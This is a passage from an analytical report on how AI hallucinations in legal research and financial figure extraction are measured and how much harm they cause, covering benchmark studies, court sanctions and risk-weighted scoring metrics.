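Most research on medical summaries does not examine harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues of 30 studies of medical summarisation. Only two tested their systems on data from institutions or populations not involved in development, and only one analysed risks to patient safety.

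Hallucination rates in the review ranged from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent, depending on the task and how researchers measured them. Asgari and colleagues reported the lowest rate, and the review also cites their finding that 44 per cent of hallucinations could affect diagnosis or management. Theirs may therefore be the one study with a safety analysis. If so, the best-known estimate of severity in this field comes from a company testing notes for its own product.

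Khoruzhaya and colleagues propose a 24-item checklist for future studies. In it, they warn that ROUGE and BLEU may be insufficient in medicine and ask for at least two independent experts to review the outputs. The panel that wrote the checklist agreed that researchers should assess the clinical impact of hallucinations as well as their frequency. However, the two items in its safety section are ethical approval and data anonymisation. Potential impact on clinical decisions appears elsewhere, as something a study's clinical metrics "may include".

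## Law: real citations that do not support the claim

A doctor can check a discharge summary against one patient's record, but a lawyer checking a legal claim has to read the case it cites and know what courts and legislatures have done since. Overlap scores and consistency checks compare one text with another, so at best they compare the claim with the cited case and miss any later change in the law.

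### What makes a legal claim safe to rely on

Before relying on a cited case, a lawyer needs to know four things:

1. The case exists.
2. It supports the claim. What counts is the holding, the ruling on a point of law that decided the case. A judgment also sets out the parties' arguments and the lower court's reasoning, and the judges may go on to reject both.
3. It binds the court that will hear the dispute. Courts must follow the higher courts in their own system, but a Texas judge doesn't have to follow a Californian court on a question of state law.
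4. It is still good law, meaning that no later court has overruled it and no legislature has changed the rule.

| | Overlap score | Consistency check | Accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | No | Yes, if the program has to find the cited case itself | Yes, if the rater looks it up |
| Does it support the claim? | No, only whether the wording is similar | Partly | Yes, if the rater reads it |
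| Does it bind the court? | No | No | Yes, if the rater knows which court it is |
| Is it still good law? | No | No | Yes, if the rater checks later decisions |

An accuracy rating can cover all four, but only if the rater does legal research for every answer. A rater, whether a person or an LLM, can't judge the last two from the answer and the cited passage alone.

### An exact quotation from an overruled case

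Suppose police in California stop a driver who has no identification on her, search her car for a licence without a warrant, and find drugs. Her lawyer asks an AI tool whether the search was legal. The tool quotes a passage from *In re Arturo D.*, in which the California Supreme Court allowed such searches. The case is real, the quotation is exact, and the court's decisions bind the state's other courts. But the court overruled *Arturo D.* in 2019, in *People v. Lopez*.

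BLEU and ROUGE-L are both 1 if an evaluator scores the answer against the passage in the judgment or against a reference written before 2019. A consistency check with *Arturo D.* as its source also gives a score of 1, because the judgment supports the answer's only claim. A lawyer who trusted the answer might never ask the judge to exclude the drugs, and the client could go to prison on evidence that the court might have thrown out.

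Updating the reference barely helps. If it now reads "Police may not search a car without a warrant just to find the driver's identification", an answer that states the old rule by omitting only the word "not" has a ROUGE-L of 0.97.

Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, made a similar error in practice. It described *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *Lopez*, the decision that overruled it, as support.

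### Testing three research tools

The best-known test of AI legal research tools found real citations that did not support the claims attached to them. Earlier work had tested general-purpose chatbots that answered legal questions from memory. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) found that they hallucinated on 58 to 82 per cent of legal queries on average. Those models are now long out of date. By 2024, legal publishers were already selling tools that retrieve real documents before answering, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

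Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that kind of claim on Lexis+ AI and two products from Thomson Reuters: Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered their 202 questions in advance, so that they couldn't select the ones the tools got wrong:

- 80 general research questions, some of them from bar exams
- 70 questions about law that differs between places or has changed
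- 30 questions of simple fact, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 questions that rest on a mistaken view of the law

Legal experts graded each response by hand as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then graded the correct responses for groundedness, or whether the cited source supported the answer. For example, "yes" is the correct answer to whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. That answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, ungrounded if it cites nothing, and misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

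"Misgrounded" usually describes a claim whose cited source exists but doesn't support it. Magesh and colleagues also use the term when the source supports the claim but doesn't govern the question, because it comes from the wrong jurisdiction or a later court has overruled it. They count a response as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it is a refusal or is ungrounded.

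| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

The last column follows from the other three. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have nearly the same overall hallucination rate, but a full answer from Ask Practical Law AI was about twice as likely to contain a hallucination. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval, but the answers the two Thomson Reuters products did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

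Magesh and colleagues also looked for the causes of each hallucination, sometimes finding more than one. Reasoning errors contributed to 61 per cent of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28 per cent of Lexis+ AI's. According to one Westlaw answer, the court in *Doo v. Packwood* had found a ban on running a grocery store potentially unenforceable. The trial court had found this, but the appeal court reversed it. A good consistency check might catch a mistake like this.

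It would be much less likely to catch an inapplicable authority, such as an overruled case or one from the wrong jurisdiction. This contributed to 38 per cent of hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, 34 per cent from Ask Practical Law AI and 23 per cent from Westlaw. Multiplying these shares by each tool's hallucination rate gives between 6 and 8 per cent of all responses for each tool. The tools therefore relied on inapplicable law at similar rates, though they differed widely in how often they misread a source.

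The headline rates combine false and misgrounded answers, so they don't show how often the law was right but the citation was wrong. Partly correct answers count as correct, so an answer could leave out a decisive exception and still pass. A fourth person regraded 48 responses and agreed with the original labels on 85 per cent of them (a kappa of 0.77). That is good agreement on the labels, but nobody graded how much harm the answers could cause.

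Labels can also go out of date. Ask Practical Law AI generated an answer that courts in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, could bar people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns. The graders marked this as a hallucination because the circuit's appeals court had struck down the federal ban in 2023. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, about two months after the test. A benchmark with the old label would now mark a correct statement of the law as false.

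### What the rates say about current products

The tests ran from March to May 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that they predate both Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, and the version of CoCounsel that Westlaw released that August. Both companies disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate, but it has not published the data. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave 17 to 33 per cent as the current rate at which such tools hallucinate. The figures are good evidence that retrieval didn't solve the problem in 2024, but they don't reliably indicate how often a 2026 product gets the law wrong.

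In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how a newer product, CoCounsel, failed. A court-appointed lawyer had used it to draft briefs challenging part of his client's prison sentence. Three quotations cited real authorities, but none of the quoted words appeared in them. The main brief also claimed that an earlier decision, *United States v. Washington*, had reversed a sentence increase like the one Farris was fighting, when that decision had upheld it. One case can't establish an error rate, but Magesh and colleagues had found the same kinds of error two years earlier.

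### Sanctions since *Mata*

The first widely known case involved invented decisions rather than misread ones. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), a passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose the airline's motion to dismiss his injury suit, and their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

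England's main ruling is the High Court's *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which two judges dealt with lawyers who had cited fictitious cases in separate proceedings. They decided against contempt proceedings but told law firm partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures", according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025). An earlier judge in the same dispute had referred the legal team to its regulators and ordered it to pay wasted costs over five fictitious citations. The solicitors had called the citations "cosmetic errors", according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025), and that judge could not establish whether AI had produced them.

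Some recent penalties are much heavier. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark suit in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. After he filed more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment in February 2026, so his client lost without a decision on the merits. In October, the judge also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Some fines are still small. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that a Delaware judge imposed $3,000 in sanctions on two lawyers in November 2026.

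Most counts of such cases come from a database maintained by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin. According to Vaquill, a legal AI vendor, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States. The total was 1,455 in mid-May, so the database grew by about five cases a day. More lawyers may be using AI carelessly, but courts may also be looking harder and readers may be sending Charlotin more examples. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, so the count can't be turned into a rate.

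### The errors courts catch

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, so someone first has to notice the error. An opponent has reason to be suspicious when a search for a cited case finds nothing, but if the case is real and was misread, the opponent has to read it to discover the problem.

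Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois lawsuit in which the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed that one key case in the other side's brief did not exist. The lead defence lawyer replied that it was one citation out of 58. The plaintiffs' lawyers then found 14 places where the cited cases did not support the claims. The court ordered the firm and the lawyer who had used ChatGPT to pay a total of $60,000 in sanctions. Without the invented case, perhaps nobody would have checked whether the other citations supported the claims. In *Farris*, the judges first became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

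Judges may notice that a lawyer has misread a real case and still not count it with the fabricated citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reprints a New York ruling that fined a lawyer $2,500 for fabricated citations. The judge expressly excluded citations to real cases on the right topic whose holdings the lawyer had "completely mischaracterized". He said these were grossly misleading and might deserve sanctions, but he based the fine only on the fabrications.

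The effect on the records could be large. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 bad citations, 200 to invented cases and 800 to misread ones. If courts catch half of the invented cases and one in 20 of the misreadings, the records will contain 100 invented cases and 40 misreadings. Invented cases would then be 71 per cent of recorded errors but only 20 per cent of all errors. These catch rates are hypothetical because nobody has measured the true ones.

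Charlotin does record misreadings when a court discusses them, and his entry for *Mata* lists seven misrepresented cases alongside ten fabricated ones. But the database is a poor guide to which tools are safest. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that most people in the database used mainstream chatbots, and that the data suggests specialised legal tools are more reliable. They may well be, but a tool that retrieves real cases will tend to misread cases more often than it invents them, so it would look reliable in the database even if it made as many errors as a chatbot.

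Stanford's AI institute, HAI, also argues in its summary of the study by Magesh and colleagues that a misgrounded answer may be more harmful than an invented case. In the risk formula, this means it is more likely to go uncaught. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure how often lawyers catch either kind of error.

### Research memos, filings and deadlines

An overruled case does little harm in a first research memo if the lawyer then reads it and checks its history. It may even help by leading the lawyer to the decision that replaced it. Magesh and colleagues accept this, although they graded such citations as misgrounded.

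Opposing lawyers have a reason to look for errors in a court filing. If *Arturo D.* appeared in the prosecutor's brief instead of in the tool's advice to the defence, the driver's lawyer would probably answer with *Lopez*. The prosecutor might then lose some credibility but not the case. In May 2026, a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 for seven false or misrepresented quotations that Claude had written, but still granted part of the motion that contained them. But in Farris's case, the Sixth Circuit removed his lawyer and ordered new briefs, which delayed his appeal.

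Mistakes about deadlines are more dangerous because the other side has no reason to correct them in time. Suppose a tool tells an injured person that she has three years to sue when the law allows two. The defendant may first hear of the claim in the third year and will then ask the court to dismiss it, and by then correcting the mistake won't revive it.

A false answer about deadlines can also lead someone to give up too soon. In one test response, Westlaw's tool cited a non-existent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules as stating that certain deadlines were "jurisdictional". A court can't overlook a missed jurisdictional deadline, even if the other side doesn't object. These deadlines probably weren't jurisdictional, so a creditor who believed the answer might have dropped a late claim that could still have succeeded.

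The risk depends on the reader as much as on the timing. A lawyer can read the cited case, has tools to check its history, and has a professional duty to do both. A tenant without a lawyer may not know that courts can overrule a case. If a chatbot cites a real decision and wrongly tells her that she has no defence against eviction, she may move out without filing anything. No judge would then find the error, and it would not reach Charlotin's database.

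Magesh and colleagues also worried that people without lawyers would ask questions based on a mistaken view of the law and that the tools would answer as if that view were correct. Their results were fairly reassuring. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected the false premise, while Ask Practical Law AI usually declined to answer. But the sample had only 22 such questions, all written by people who knew what the mistake was.

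### Checking that a citation exists

Software can look up every citation in a database of judgments and flag those it can't find. The check is inexpensive, repeatable and doesn't need a language model. It could have flagged the six invented citations in *Mata* and the 14 in the trademark case, where the lawyer had put his brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. Invented cases waste courts' time and can cause clients to lose, so every firm that uses AI has good reason to run such a check. Charlotin has built a reference checker.

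But a lookup settles only the first of the four questions. Every authority the Sixth Circuit questioned in *Farris* would have passed it. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, in every answer and still have "hallucination-free" citations in this narrow sense. According to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, at least one lawyer relied on LexisNexis's promise, quoting it in a filing in a US case to defend the citations, and later had to pay a $3,500 fine.

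Software can do more than look up a citation. Searching a judgment for a quotation's exact words would have exposed the three false quotations in *Farris*. That search would not flag the quotation from *Arturo D.*, but a citator might. Citators, such as KeyCite on Westlaw and Shepard's on Lexis, mark cases that later courts have overruled or criticised. A KeyCite warning can mean that a case is bad law on just one point, which may not be the point the brief cites it for, so someone still has to read the later decision.

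Citators also check the case an answer cites, which may not be the case its rule comes from. In a trial run excluded from the published rates, Lexis+ AI cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* for the constitutional test for abortion laws. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and Shepard's marked it as sound. But the answer's rule came from the *Reynolds* court's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case and cited nothing. Magesh and colleagues suspect the tool was suppressing citations to cases with a warning, which would leave a citator with nothing to check.

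A consistency check that reads the whole judgment can test whether the case supports the claim, but judgments contain many statements that the court did not endorse. For example, Westlaw's tool wrote that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in things they created in the online game Second Life. A checker that looks for the best-matching sentence would find one with almost the same words, but in that sentence the judge was describing what Linden, the company being sued, had announced to its players.

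## Finance: small numerical errors that change a decision

The size of a numerical error is a poor guide to its harm, because a decision can depend on whether a figure is above or below a limit. An overlap score treats a number as just another word. A program can compare an answer with the revenue stated in a company's annual report, which makes figures look easier to check than legal rulings, but the program still needs a rule for how close the answer has to be.

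### Two wrong figures

Suppose the reference is "Revenue was 4.2 million dollars" and a model writes "Revenue was 4.2 billion dollars". The answer is wrong by a factor of 1,000, but its ROUGE-1 score, which measures shared words, is 0.80 because four of the five words match (counting 4.2 as one word). The correct answer "Sales came to $4,200,000" scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

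Comparing the numbers instead of the words would solve this problem. But graders often accept any answer within a set percentage of the right one, to avoid penalising harmless rounding, and this tolerance can hide an error that matters.

A loan agreement might require a company to keep its debt at or below 3.50 times its annual earnings. If the true ratio is 3.52, the company has broken the agreement, and the lender may be able to demand repayment or renegotiate. If a model gives the ratio as 3.49, the error is under 1 per cent, but a lender relying on that figure would miss the breach.

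| | True figure | Reported figure | Error | With a 1% tolerance | Effect on the loan decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 3.52 | 3.49 | 0.9% | Correct | The lender misses the breach |
| Employees | 10,000 | 10,500 | 5% | Wrong | Probably none |

A tolerance of 0.5 per cent would reject the 3.49 but accept the same answer if the true ratio were 3.505. A better test would check whether the reported and true figures are on the same side of the limit. The evaluator would have to know the limit, which a general benchmark doesn't include.

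The revenue error is far larger but could carry less risk. A lender who knows the borrower is a small firm would probably notice revenue of 4.2 billion dollars, but 3.49 looks plausible.

### Six kinds of numerical error

Overlap scores are unreliable for all six errors below, because each may change only a word or a number. The other methods differ in which errors they detect.

| Error | Example | Consistency check | Exact match with the right answer | 5% tolerance |
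|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale or unit | $150 instead of $150 million | Catches it only if it reads the table's units | Catches it | Catches it |
| Fiscal period | Last year's revenue given as this year's | May miss it, because the number is in the source | Catches it | Misses it if the two years are within 5% |
| Sign | A $6 million fall reported as a rise | Should catch it, if it reads the filing's minus signs correctly | Catches it, unless the grader ignores signs | Same as exact match |
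| Original figure instead of restated | Revenue of $980 million, which the company later corrected to $940 million | Misses it if the source is the old filing | Catches it if the answer key is up to date | Misses it, because the gap is 4.3% |
| Wrong entity | A subsidiary's debt given as the whole group's | Catches it only if it checks whose debt it is | Catches it | Misses it if the two debts are within 5% |
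| Calculation from correct inputs | A share of 19.1% instead of 17.5% | Catches it only if it redoes the calculation correctly | Catches it | Catches it, but a 10% tolerance wouldn't |

Exact match catches small numerical errors best, but it needs an answer key, and a bank asking a new question doesn't have one. It can also reject a correct answer, such as "$1.23 billion" when the key has "$1,230 million".

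*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 190 wrong answers from AI agents that research companies. One agent calculated that lower interest rates would change Citibank's pension expense by −27 + 21 = −6 million dollars, but then reported a $6 million increase. Another retrieved two possible denominators for one segment's share of Caterpillar's revenue and used the wrong one. A third read the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9 per cent, when it had risen by 65.6 per cent.

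Wide tolerances are reasonable for studying how a model's knowledge varies from year to year. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (2025) tested GPT-4o on companies' past finances and got consistent results with thresholds of 5, 10 and 20 per cent. But all three thresholds would accept the 3.49.

### FinanceBench

*FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) introduced 10,231 questions about the public filings of 40 US-listed companies. The researchers tested 16 combinations of model and set-up on 150 of the questions and graded every answer by hand. They allowed very small rounding errors and accepted an answer in billions when the question asked for millions.

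The best-known result is that GPT-4 Turbo failed on 81 per cent of the questions when it had to search a shared collection of filings. Most of these failures were not false answers:

| Set-up with the shared collection | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| Llama 2 | 19% | 70% | 11% |

The two models have the same accuracy, but Llama 2 gave five times as many wrong answers. The "wrong" category also groups together small miscalculations, errors of several orders of magnitude, and growth reported as a fall, so it doesn't show how serious either model's errors were.

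These models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the questions. *Bad Genius* (2026) tested a GPT-5.4-based agent on them, and *AgenticRAG* (2026) used an LLM judge to grade answers, along with a manual review.

### FAITH

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models on figures from the annual reports of 453 large US companies. They hid one figure in a sentence and asked the model to recover it from the report's tables and the surrounding text. The model could read some figures directly from a table but had to calculate others.

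| Model | All figures (2,406) | Direct lookup (1,606) | Calculation with three or more measures (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% | 91.1% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0% | 34.7% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues describe a failure rate of 10 to 20 per cent on the hardest calculations as a critical barrier. For the two best models, that is one or two mistakes in ten questions. In a smaller, human-labelled set, Claude Sonnet 4 got only three of the eight hardest questions right. Both samples are too small to give a reliable error rate.

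Another reason for caution is that Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 also chose the questions, since a figure stayed in the main set only if all three judged it answerable. The published breakdown for Claude Sonnet 4 allows an overall score of at most 93 per cent, so at least one of the model's published numbers must be wrong.

The grading program converts the answer and the original figure to the same scale, then rounds both to the precision of the less precise one, so "USD 1.23 billion" matches "$1,230 million". But a less precise answer can be further from the true figure and still match. If the true debt ratio is 3.52 and a model answers 3.5, both round to 3.5 and the answer counts as correct, even though 3.5 is within the loan limit and the true ratio exceeds it.

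The rule can also be too strict. One hidden figure was the $20.2 million that a property fund paid for a 90 per cent share in a venture, which bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the mortgage and answered $55.9 million, which is 90 per cent of the purchase price. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the mortgage from a table, subtracted it and got $20.2 million. But without rounding along the way, the same calculation gives $20.1 million, which the program would mark wrong.

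Scale errors were common. Llama 3.3 70B often found the right number but left off "million" or "billion". According to Zhang and colleagues, correcting scale errors alone would raise its score from 37.0 to 57.7 per cent. That is about a third of its mistakes. A reader who took a number literally when "million" or "billion" was missing would be off by a factor of at least a million.

*BigFinanceBench* (2026) covers newer models and has 928 questions. Graders mark each answer against a rubric, which has 17 criteria on average. Calculation scores ranged from 84.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 87.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, with GPT-5.5 at 86.3 per cent. Each score covers a different number of answers, from 181 to 444, so these small gaps are weak evidence about which model calculates best.

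### Exact quotations, wrong figures

A bank could require a model to quote the line that each figure comes from. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, tested this with ten small open models and 1,000 questions about recent filings by 45 large US companies. Each question came with three pages of text, and the model had to give the figure, its scale, the page and an exact quotation containing the number. A program checked the page and the quotation, then compared the figure with the machine-readable data that companies include in their filings.

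The ten models gave 944 answers that passed every check on the evidence but had a wrong figure, with between 36 and 151 per model. Of these errors, 57 per cent were in the scale or unit, 30 per cent came from the right line but the wrong period or column, and 13 per cent were for the wrong item.

One question was about Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the nine months to September 2025. Qwen3.5-9B answered −$2,874 million and correctly quoted the line "Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145". The right answer, $3,145 million, was in the next column. A check that only tests whether the number appears in the quotation can't detect this error.

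Letting a model try again after a failed check slightly improved accuracy but never reduced the number of wrong figures that passed. For four models, it clearly increased that number. A model could keep its wrong figure and find another line that contained it.

Longer reasoning worked better, but accuracy didn't always show it:

| Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy | Wrong figures that passed every check, per 1,000 answers |
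|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 82.7% | 36 |
| With longer reasoning | 74.6% | 16 |

Accuracy fell largely because the model often reached its length limit before giving a usable answer. A missing answer is inconvenient, but unlike a wrong figure, it can't be copied into a loan file. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose the version with more than twice as many undetected wrong figures.

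Nandula didn't grade whether numbers were positive or negative, because filings show negative numbers inconsistently. A loss reported as a profit of the same size would therefore have counted as correct. An AI assistant reviewed the dataset, and Nandula did not independently verify the full sample.

Guan and colleagues found a different mix of errors. In 145 of their 190 cases (76 per cent), the earliest mistake was missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and only two cases began with an arithmetic or sign error. Their agents had to find the evidence themselves, whereas Nandula supplied the right page for every answerable question. An LLM classified the errors and no person checked its labels, so the shares are approximate, but they suggest that a calculator alone would prevent few of these agents' mistakes.

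### Automatic checkers

LLM detectors can catch some changes that barely affect overlap scores. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, had an LLM write false answers to questions about company filings. The answers with a false number or name kept much of the correct wording. Another LLM, used as a detector, missed 6.8 per cent of the numerical errors, 17.6 per cent of the wrong names and 38.2 per cent of the reasoning errors.

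A second table in the same paper implies that the detector missed 27.1 per cent of the wrong names, so the exact rates are uncertain. Chen and colleagues also report 95.6 per cent accuracy for an improved detector, but its instructions included the correct answer, and a bank that already had that answer wouldn't need the detector.

False alarms are another problem. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) planted errors of 0.5 to 20 per cent in company accounts and asked LLMs whether the accounts were consistent. In nine of the 14 complete runs, the model flagged at least 95 per cent of the accounts that had no planted error, so a reviewer would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

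One model raised no false alarms on 43 clean sets of accounts and caught all 62 planted errors. When Panda rounded the figures as real accounts do, the model caught only 79 per cent. Rounding can hide an error. If revenue of $4.2 billion is wrong by 0.5 per cent, the accounts may still show $4.2 billion.

Panda's paper also contains an error that a quotation check would miss. It states that the top models in *FAITH* fell from 95.6 per cent on simple lookups to nearly 0 on the hardest calculations. *FAITH* does report 95.6 per cent, but as Claude Sonnet 4's overall score, and that model got eight of the ten hardest calculations right.

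*FinVerify* uses an LLM to identify each figure's period, unit and company, then checks them with fixed rules in ordinary program code. In one test, the code could compare answers with data companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. When the system made a decision, it was right 97.0 per cent of the time, compared with 58.0 per cent for an LLM judge.

The advantage was smaller without such complete data. Of the research agents' answers that *FinVerify* accepted, 76.7 per cent were correct, compared with 56.4 per cent of those the judge accepted. So nearly a quarter of the answers *FinVerify* accepted were wrong. It also abstained more often than the judge.

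### What happens to the figure

The risk from a wrong figure depends on who might catch it, whether someone acts on it and how much harm follows. If the debt ratio of 3.49 appears in an analyst's draft note, an editor may check it against the company's accounts and correct it in a minute. In a credit review, the same figure could lead a bank to leave the loan alone and lose its chance to renegotiate while the borrower can still pay. If the figure appears in a regulatory filing, outsiders may rely on it before the company publicly corrects it.

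Retail customers may be the least likely to notice an error. Suppose a chatbot gives a fund's annual charge as 0.15 per cent when it is 1.5 per cent. A customer invests $10,000 for 20 years, and the fund earns 5 per cent a year before charges. With the charge subtracted from each year's return, the customer would expect about $25,800 but receive about $19,900.

As with clinical notes, a low error rate per claim can still leave many documents with an error. Guan and colleagues cite research on AI-written investment memos in which few claims were wrong, but a substantial share of the memos contained claims that official disclosures contradicted.

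There is little public evidence of actual losses. *FAITH* mentions financial losses and compliance violations only as possible results, and *FinanceBench* and Nandula's study measure wrong answers but not their effect on decisions. Courts publish rulings about invented cases, but a bank that finds a wrong ratio in a credit file has little reason to announce it, so the lack of known cases doesn't show that losses are rare. High error rates on benchmarks don't establish how common losses are either, because staff may catch the errors first.

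### Financial supervisors

FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, added material on generative AI to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Dewan writes in *FINRA Annual Regulatory Oversight Report Highlights GenAI and Cyber Threats* that the report lists hallucinations among the risks of AI agents. DLA Piper writes in *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) that the report also covers testing, monitoring and the use of outside suppliers, and that FINRA expects firms to adapt their written supervisory procedures to the technology they use.

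Since 2011, US guidance known as SR 11-7 had set out how banks should check that their models work for their intended purpose. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with guidance that they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

The new guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to the consultancy Patomak in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It still covers other kinds of AI model, so it could apply to the conventional model a bank uses to score a borrower's credit but not to the LLM that summarises the same borrower's accounts.

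Even where it applies, the guidance is not binding. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". Banks can still choose to validate LLMs the way they validate other models. In July 2026, the consultancy CRA wrote in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) that the agencies were planning a public request for information on generative and agentic AI.

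## Scores that weigh harm

An ordinary accuracy rate gives the same weight to a wrong debt ratio that hides a breach of a loan agreement as to a slightly wrong number of employees. To weight errors by the harm they could do, someone has to decide how much worse one is than another. Researchers have based these weights on the test question, the wording of the answer, or the action the answer recommends.

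### Weighting the question

*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* tests models that answer questions about images. Its benchmark has 2,170 pairs of an image and a question, and annotators gave each pair a risk level, r, from 1 to 5 for the potential harm of a wrong answer. A question about the colour of a car has a risk level of 1. The researchers can then average any of their hallucination metrics, M, by risk:

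risk-weighted mean = Σ (r × M) ÷ Σ r

The sums run over all the questions, and M is between 0 (no hallucination) and 1. Suppose a test has only two questions, one asking for the colour of a car (r = 1) and the other asking what a brain scan shows (r = 5). In this example, M is 1 if the answer contains a hallucination and 0 if it doesn't.

| The model's only mistake | Ordinary mean | Risk-weighted mean |
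|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong colour for the car | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Calls a scan normal when it shows a bleed | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Reports the bleed but invents the date of the scan | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The weighting distinguishes the car question from the scan question, which the ordinary mean doesn't. But it gives both mistakes about the scan the same weight, because r is set by question rather than by error.

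For one of the paper's metrics, an LLM judge rates how severe a hallucination is from 0 to 10, so M could be lower for the invented date than for the missed bleed. This could help, but only if the judge takes "severe" to mean harmful and not just far from the truth.

The scale also limits the weight given to harm. The most dangerous question counts five times as much as the most trivial one, but in the earlier two-system example, the ranking changed only when a severe error counted more than 13.5 times as much as a minor one.

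In the paper's table, only one of the four metrics supports its claim that risk weighting brings them closer to human judgement. Agreement with human annotators (Cohen's kappa) rose from 0.553 to 0.582 for the judge's 0-to-10 ratings, but fell from 0.287 to 0.260 for another metric and barely changed for the other two. The comparison also can't show whether the risk levels are right, because it takes them as given.

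*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omissions, gives each response 0 to 4 points for the harm of what it leaves out, then multiplies the points by a weight for the urgency of the situation. The weight is 4 for emergencies in which the first hour matters and 1 for control questions where caution is the right response. In such an emergency, an omission given 1 point for harm therefore scores 4, and one given 4 points scores 16.

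### Weighting the words

Doshi's Risk-Sensitive Hallucination Score (RSHS) is based on risky phrases in the answer and does not use the question. The phrases belong to six categories, and each has a weight.

| Category | Examples and weights |
|---|---|
| Doses | A number with a unit such as mg (3.0), "twice daily" (1.5) |
| Treatment directives | "Start" or "stop" (1.2), "double" (2.0) |
| Contraindications and prohibitions | "Contraindicated" (2.5), "do not" (1.2) |
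| Urgency | "Call 911" (3.0), "do not seek medical care" (4.0) |
| High-alert medicines | Warfarin or insulin (2.5) |
| Overconfidence | "Definitely" (1.2) |

The score adds up the weights of the phrases it finds and divides by a number that grows slowly with the length of the answer:

RSHS = sum of weights ÷ (1 + log(1 + number of tokens))

In one of Doshi's test prompts, a patient who has had chest tightness and shortness of breath for a few hours asks whether to wait it out at home. Both can be symptoms of a heart attack. The scores below are for four invented replies, using the natural logarithm and counting each word as one token.

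| Reply | Phrases found | RSHS |
|---|---|---|
| "Call 911 now." | "Call 911" (3.0) | 1.26 |
| "Call an ambulance now." | None | 0 |
| "Yes, you can wait this out at home." | None | 0 |
| "Do not seek medical care." | "Do not seek medical care" (4.0), "do not" (1.2) | 1.86 |

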